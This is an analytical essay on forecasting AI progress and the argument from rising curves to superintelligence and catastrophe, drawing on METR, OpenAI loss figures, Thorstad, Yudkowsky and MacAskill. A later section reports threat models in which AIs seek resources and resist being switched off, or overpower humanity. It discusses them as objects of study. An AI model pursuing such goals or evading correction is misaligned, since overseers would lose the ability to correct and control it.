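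One forecast of the next model did well. In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours from its scores on other tests. A month later, METR reported at least 16 hours, though with a range so wide that many other guesses would also have fallen within it.

The second bend, due in June 2026, is harder to check because METR's original series ended in May. Naam reports that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. That could mean the curve bent in the summer, or that the curve for messy everyday work had been flatter than METR's all along.

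### The return of pretraining

Ge and colleagues' explanation can be tested separately from their curve. If growth in base ability had peaked in 2024, pretraining should have yielded less and less after that.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026 and written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, which are usual here, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical p of 40%, and 0.76 to 47%.

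Mowshowitz (TheZvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI, and that reasoning had kept progress going. But the stall was temporary. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a note for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

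Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one.

The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. By the dates Ge and colleagues use, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out about a year apart, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. The new pace is only about twice as fast as that. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the older and newer figures hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

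gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was simply catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that appeared around the kink as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI itself attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. If so, the fast pace could end when the stored-up improvements run out.

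The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic has a similar rival explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still being updated, notes that OpenAI drove the industry's speed-up in 2024. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Training in reasoning may have given each company a one-time boost, at different times, without any help from AIs doing research.

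Someone who had fitted an S-curve to OpenAI's loss in late 2025 would have found a floor near 0.9 and had good reason to believe in it. But growth can also stop for years because engineers are stuck, and in the data this looks the same as a real limit.

A renewed stall in pretraining would not stop progress altogether, either. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, later ones still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a range from 35% to 75%. It is unclear whether this holds for the leading companies' models. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not measure what models learn in later training.

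### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand the process behind the trend. Epidemiologists do this when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For people who don't trust any model of AI progress, he recommends Lindy's law, according to which a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

To derive it, suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of that life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is T years old will end within s more years only if this fraction is above T/(T + s), so

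chance of ending within s years = s / (T + s)

Alexander dates the present trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. Its chance of ending within two years was therefore 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half at seven more years. (Laplace's rule, which Davidson adapted, gives 20% for the same two years.)

By the same formula, METR's seven-month doubling trend, also about seven years old, has a 62% chance of lasting the four and a quarter years it needs to reach tasks that take a person one working year. Alexander wants anyone who says that AI will never reach some frightening level to explain what will stop it. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who says that AI will reach that level has to justify dismissing the 38% chance that the trend ends first.

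The answer also depends on when the trend began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The table shows the formula's results as of May 2026.

| What counts as the start | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 70 | 3% |
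| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in Epoch AI's index, April 2024 | 2 | about 50% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, October 2024 | 1.6 | 56% |

Each row is about a different question. The third and fourth rows concern the present fast pace, which could end with a return to the slower pace of 2019 to 2023. A trend can also end by speeding up, as this one did in 2024, and the formula doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a speedup.

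A larger difficulty is that Lindy's law assumes total ignorance, while people usually know something about the trend. By 1960, world population growth had been accelerating for at least 1,900 years, so the law would have given the acceleration about a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years. The growth rate peaked in 1968. Anyone who knew that richer families were having fewer children had a reason to expect a slowdown.

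The clearest known limit in AI is money. On the figures given earlier for the growth and price of computation, a single training run would cost $1 trillion by about 2031, roughly 1% of world output. Spending can hardly grow at that pace for long afterwards, so its growth will very probably slow by the early 2030s. Lindy's law, by contrast, gives a seven-year-old trend only a 42% chance of ending within five years. Better algorithms, or AI that does research, could keep ability rising after spending slows, and it is harder to tell when that rise would end.

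### A scale with uneven steps

The choice of scale can also make a curve bend. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each time the length of a task for people doubles, the task becomes harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs succeeded at it.

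Difficulty for AIs rose fairly steadily with the time humans need for a task, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An AI that can manage half of the three-minute tasks therefore needs to improve only slightly to manage half of the thirty-minute ones, which raises its time horizon tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold rise, but it takes a much larger improvement, because those longer tasks are harder for AIs.

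To check that they weren't just adding flexibility, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to some families of tasks and tested them on others. Their models beat the standard method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AIs of GPT-4's generation, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points nearly matched METR's original chart after rescaling. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

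No one knows how difficulty rises beyond METR's longest tasks, which are about 30 hours long. If it rises steeply, time horizons will seem to level off while AI keeps improving at the same rate. If difficulty has another flat stretch, time horizons will rise sharply without any breakthrough. Pretraining loss is also hard to extrapolate. It can't fall below some floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. Pachocki expects progress in the loss to slow as models approach it, but he also expects each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence.

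## From a rising curve to superintelligence and catastrophe

A forecaster who knew when every curve would bend would still be several steps short of predicting a catastrophe. Williams breaks the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims. AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. To get from a historical curve to a disaster, a forecaster has to add a trend at the start and harm at the end. The full chain has five steps:

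1. The trend continues.
2. AI is what continues it.
3. AI passes far beyond human ability.
4. This happens faster than institutions can adapt.
5. The result is a catastrophe.

Evidence for one step in the argument rarely supports the next. Kurzweil, for example, argues at length that the trend will continue, but he looks forward to the result.

Whether a trend continues depends on what produces it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, tested in 1942. Each time the physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little further, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, he used theory to predict that this time it would keep rising, and it doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Someone who had only a graph of the earlier pulls would have expected another plateau. Nobody yet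 has a theory of AI as good as the one Fermi used.

### Output, computing power and task length

Roodman and Karnofsky both consider AI the development most likely to continue the old growth curves of population and output. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky argues that AI able to automate science and technology could restart the feedback loop that falling birth rates ended. This argument doesn't establish when such AI will be built. Karnofsky bases his estimate on other evidence, mainly comparisons with the brain and a survey of AI researchers, and thinks it will probably arrive this century.

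None of the quantities that forecasters usually extend is a measure of intelligence.

| Quantity | How it could rise without superintelligence | How superintelligence could arrive without it rising much |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Robots build more factories and more robots | A laboratory builds it while most businesses work as before |
| Computing power | Faster chips run the same programs | Researchers find much better algorithms |
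| Length of software tasks | AI masters long tasks that a computer can mark, but not work that needs judgement | It couldn't, though METR might have no tasks long enough to show it |

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) expects many readers to find that implausible, and asks anyone who believes it to explain what they mean by "intelligent". Fisher and Severini similarly argue that a large performance figure does not by itself show intelligence, since computers have long beaten people by huge margins at simple but laborious calculations.

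Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by graphing Moore's law. He argues that the amount of computing a machine needs changes whenever somebody improves the algorithms, so there is no fixed threshold for the graph to cross. "Entirely pointless" seems too strong. More computing power has helped produce more capable AI for over a decade, so its growth is good evidence that AI will keep improving. But he is right that the graph can't show how much computing superintelligence needs, and a forecaster needs that figure to predict a date.

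### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI could far exceed human ability comes from the evolution of the brain. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly 600 million years, but our ancestors' brains quadrupled in size in the last five million, less than one per cent of that time. The human brain still looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, yet people have landed on the Moon, so a fairly small change in design seems to have brought an enormous gain in ability.

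He then asks whether each improvement was harder for evolution to produce than the last. The ape-like *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*. If the difficulty had risen tenfold with each step, the second step should have taken ten times as long as the first. Brains also kept growing, although a human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, just as people who already have enough light spend less on electricity when they buy better bulbs.

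But equal times don't imply equal effort. Once early humans competed mainly by outwitting one another, natural selection may have worked much harder on their brains, which could hide the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a small advantage s in the number of surviving offspring, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and the spread takes about

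2 × ln(population) / s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes 875 generations, or roughly 20,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance falls to about 0.06% and the spread takes around two million years. If improvements to the brain had become that small, nearly all of them would have died out. More selection can therefore explain some of the progress, but it couldn't easily have made up for a steep fall in the benefit of each improvement.

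Yudkowsky applies this to AI by assuming that engineers, who can plan ahead, will find no stage harder than blind natural selection did. He would be astonished if they took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach human level.

Progress in mathematics fits this well. AI went from making mistakes in simple arithmetic to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in about three years. But METR found in 2026 that AI systems could not design a useful test of other AI systems. The abilities of today's AI are so uneven that no moment in its development corresponds to an ape or to *Homo erectus*, so it is hard to use the comparison to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

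A common reply is that culture explains much of the gap between what chimpanzees and people can do. People are far more numerous, and they talk and write, so their discoveries accumulate across populations and centuries. If language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, the gap is weak evidence of what a better brain could achieve, and a smarter AI might never make a second leap of that size.

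Yudkowsky raises this reply himself and answers that people may have only just crossed the threshold. People can't copy a skill directly into another's brain or produce a thousand Einsteins, but AI systems could copy themselves and share what they know. He accepts that records of past growth can hardly settle whether the big gains are all in the past.

The importance of culture helps explain why AI has improved so fast. AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with knowledge that people took thousands of years to collect. That advantage shrinks once AI reaches the limits of what people have written down. It then has to make its own discoveries, as it has begun to do in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

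Human biology may be near its limit. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which could explain why people didn't evolve bigger brains. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong pressure for bigger brains recently. More intelligence may no longer have helped Stone Age people much if they were already clever enough to survive, but that wouldn't limit how intelligent a machine could be.

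### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which says that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than that AI will surpass the best humans. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, discusses a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis's assumptions about growth.

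One objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, and most advocates expect faster growth. Williams also counts the rarity of such changes as a reason for scepticism. Karnofsky replies that every view of the future is strange. Growth of 2% a year for another 10,000 years would multiply world output by about 10⁸⁶, and he argues that the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to support this. The present era of growth must therefore be a brief exception in history. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 2% growth is normal, but it doesn't show that the exception will end soon or that it will end in superintelligence.

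Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are gone no matter who is fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't solve the problem, though AI could still add enough research effort to outweigh it.

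Bottlenecks and physical limits could also slow AI progress. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can run at most ten times as fast, however much engineers speed up the rest. Transistors are now only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits prevent superintelligence only if they take effect before AI reaches it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before running into limits such as electricity supply.

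Thorstad's remaining reason is that extra computing power may bring diminishing gains in ability. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. In 2024 he challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that rises exponentially. METR published one, the time horizon, the next year.

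The chess example also depends on the scale. On the usual rating scale, a player gains 400 points when the odds of beating a given opponent rise tenfold. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so neither side can settle the question by the shape of a graph.

Thorstad finds the positive arguments for an explosion weak too. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, and compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single point on a curve, taken from the early years of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Bostrom treated the steady doubling of computing power as if constant research effort had produced it, when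 that effort had risen 18-fold.

These reasons make it hard to believe that intelligence will keep accelerating through many powers of ten. They are much weaker objections to the claim that AI will exceed the best people at nearly every intellectual task, because that may require a far smaller gain in intelligence.

### A century of progress in a decade

Karnofsky thinks this could be the most important century in human history. In *The Most Important Century*, he says there is a good chance that people will develop technologies this century that end humanity's role as the main force in world events. He also says this is the last chance to shape the transition. He compares the world to passengers on a plane accelerating down a runway who are discussing how to make their seatbelts comfortable.

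MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress within ten years, starting soon after AI can do as much research as all human researchers combined.

Their argument begins with how many AI researchers the world's computers could run. In 2025, the cost of running an AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI research effort was growing 600 times as fast, though from a much lower base.

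They then calculate how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take. They use the same research equation as Cunningham and colleagues, with a λ of 0.75 (extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work) and a β of 2.4 (ideas get harder to find quite quickly). With these values, 4% more researchers a year improves technology by 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must jump immediately by a factor of

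10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

and then grow by 40% a year, because ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast. Ten years of 40% growth is a factor of about 29, so total effort has to rise roughly 620-fold.

| Research effort after ten years | Progress in that decade, measured in years at today's pace |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 10 |
| about 620 times | 100 |
| 10 million times | more than 300 |

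The last row is their conservative scenario, in which AI's research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches people's.

Experiments and equipment would slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required effort to 10,000-fold, still far less than ten million. They also argue that AI would choose experiments far more carefully and replace some with simulations, and that fields such as mathematics hardly need experiments.

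In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test their forecast against a harder case, crediting Phil Trammell for the point. If many experiments have to follow one another, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, ten million times as many researchers would make progress about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this is close enough to ten that their case is no longer clear. Because the number of researchers would still be rising during the decade, the average pace would be only about seven times today's, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 300. Even this estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well more researchers can make up for a shortage of time.

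### Decisions in a tenth of the time

To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that the government would probably have taken a different and much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

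Accelerating progress is dangerous because human thought and institutions would stay at their old speed. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice.

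Slow institutions also slow down technology, as the vaccine example shows. Cautious regulators might delay new medicines for decades after laboratories could supply them, which would give the world that much longer to adjust. This protection works only for technologies that need permission, and people can design weapons or break into computers without it. Officials could also use AI advisers to decide faster, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think the speed of human brains and official timetables would still limit them.

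### What a growth curve leaves out

Even very fast progress beyond human ability need not be harmful. No curve of population, output, computing power or task length shows what a superintelligence would try to do. Yudkowsky, who takes the possibility of a sudden leap very seriously, writes that whether it would be good or bad depends strictly on the AI's goals. Karnofsky similarly says things could go wrong very quickly if the AI systems pursue objectives of their own that are incompatible with human ones.

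Thorstad identifies two premises about goals in the best-known argument for catastrophe, which comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help with nearly any goal. The argument also requires that the AI could overpower humanity and that people would fail to correct or restrain it in time.

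The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have harmful goals. Whether a real one would have them depends on how companies train AI and how well they can check what it has learned. Researchers can study this question by experimenting on AI systems, but thousands of years of economic history are irrelevant to it.

The speed of progress does matter for one of these premises, that a single AI or its owner could dominate everyone else. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader's system is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's, but if ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable.

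For this reason, Thorstad thinks people who expect slower growth have more to explain. They must show how one system could take control with rivals close behind, and how AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would not. If the danger is distant, they must also explain why people should act now rather than leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about the AI they face.

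### Fast growth without disaster, and danger without an explosion

Hanson has long expected extremely fast growth without expecting one AI to take over. As Yudkowsky understands Hanson's view, each AI would contribute only a tiny part of all progress, because AI research draws on the whole world economy. Growth would speed up gradually as machines did more of the work. The economy might eventually double every few months, with enormous upheaval, but people would have some chance to react.

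They would have to react quickly, because an economy that doubles every three months is 16 times as large after a year. But if many companies and countries shared in that growth, none would automatically gain control of the rest. Humanity also survived both earlier jumps in Hanson's history, to farming and to industry, though this is limited reassurance because people did the new work in both cases and machines would do it this time.

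The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion misses much of the danger. He points out that nobody counted AI's three-year leap in mathematics as an explosion. If progress merely continues at its present rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Proving that AI research can't sustain its own acceleration therefore wouldn't prove that AI will be safe. Steady progress does leave more time to notice and fix problems than an explosion would, provided that people use it.

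Catastrophe might not require an AI with harmful goals, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence could use it to seize power, and that rapid research could produce new weapons of mass destruction. To predict these catastrophes, an argument from a rising curve would still need premises about people's goals.

Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, worries most about AI worsening existing problems such as mass surveillance and inequality. Hindustan Times reports his finding that societies rarely collapse from a single cause. The Western Roman Empire, for example, fell in 476 after centuries of political turmoil, economic trouble and military defeats. If modern societies are similar, AI could contribute to a collapse without being superintelligent, and no particular date on a curve would mark the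 start of the danger. Evidence for this kind of collapse is not necessarily evidence for a sudden AI takeover, or vice versa.

### Multiplying the probabilities

A chain of steps is less likely to happen in full than any one of its steps. The table shows the chance that all five steps happen if each has the same probability once the earlier ones have happened.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
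|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who gives every step an 80% chance should still think this particular route to catastrophe will probably not happen. Stories about the future often seem more convincing than they should, because each event follows naturally from the one before and readers don't notice that each added event makes the whole story less likely.

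The calculation goes wrong if the forecaster treats connected steps as independent. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will far exceed human ability and a 50% chance that change will outrun institutions. Multiplying these gives 25%. But AI that far exceeds human ability would make the second outcome more likely. If it raises the chance of that outcome to 80%, the chance of both is 40%.

The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Five steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%. If a critic splits every step in two and assigns 80% to each part, the combined probability falls to 11% for the same scenario. Each part should get a higher probability than the whole step, but people are often reluctant to assign 95% or 99% to any future event.

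Multiplying the steps also gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, think there is roughly an even chance that AI research on software would keep accelerating by itself. If a century of progress in a decade required that acceleration, it could be no more than about 50% likely. They think such progress is more likely than not, because in their conservative scenario it happens without that acceleration. Similarly, someone who gives the five-step chain a 17% chance of holding, and catastrophe a 5% chance if the chain breaks, should put the total chance of catastrophe at about 21%. The other routes to catastrophe include people misusing AI and the slower kind of collapse that Kemp describes.

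### Forecasts that speed up the race

Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace this idea to Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be first because the advantage would be so great.

Warnings of disaster can have the same effect. The Hindustan Times reports a fear that repeated warnings about the harm AI could do to people and vital infrastructure have convinced countries that building it would give them an overwhelming strategic advantage. Frightening predictions from AI companies also strengthen the case for investing in those companies.

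Some forecasts have encouraged people to build AI. Kurzweil's curves helped to persuade Legg that human-level AI might come early, and Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. Thorstad recalls that Yudkowsky, when young, founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and described reaching it as fast as possible as the "Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning about the dangers. But companies also build AI because customers pay for it, and nobody has measured how much of the race to build it comes from belief in a predicted arrival date.

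Even if the charge is true, it doesn't make the forecasts wrong. A prediction that makes everyone hurry is more likely to come true. Predictions can also prevent what they describe, as when models of the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to impose lockdowns, which helped prevent the worst projected outcomes. According to Hindustan Times, warnings can lead to useful action when they describe credible consequences and a way to avoid them. A date alone includes no way to avoid the outcome, so a government that expects a rival to have superintelligence by 2028, and knows nothing else about it, mainly has a reason to hurry.
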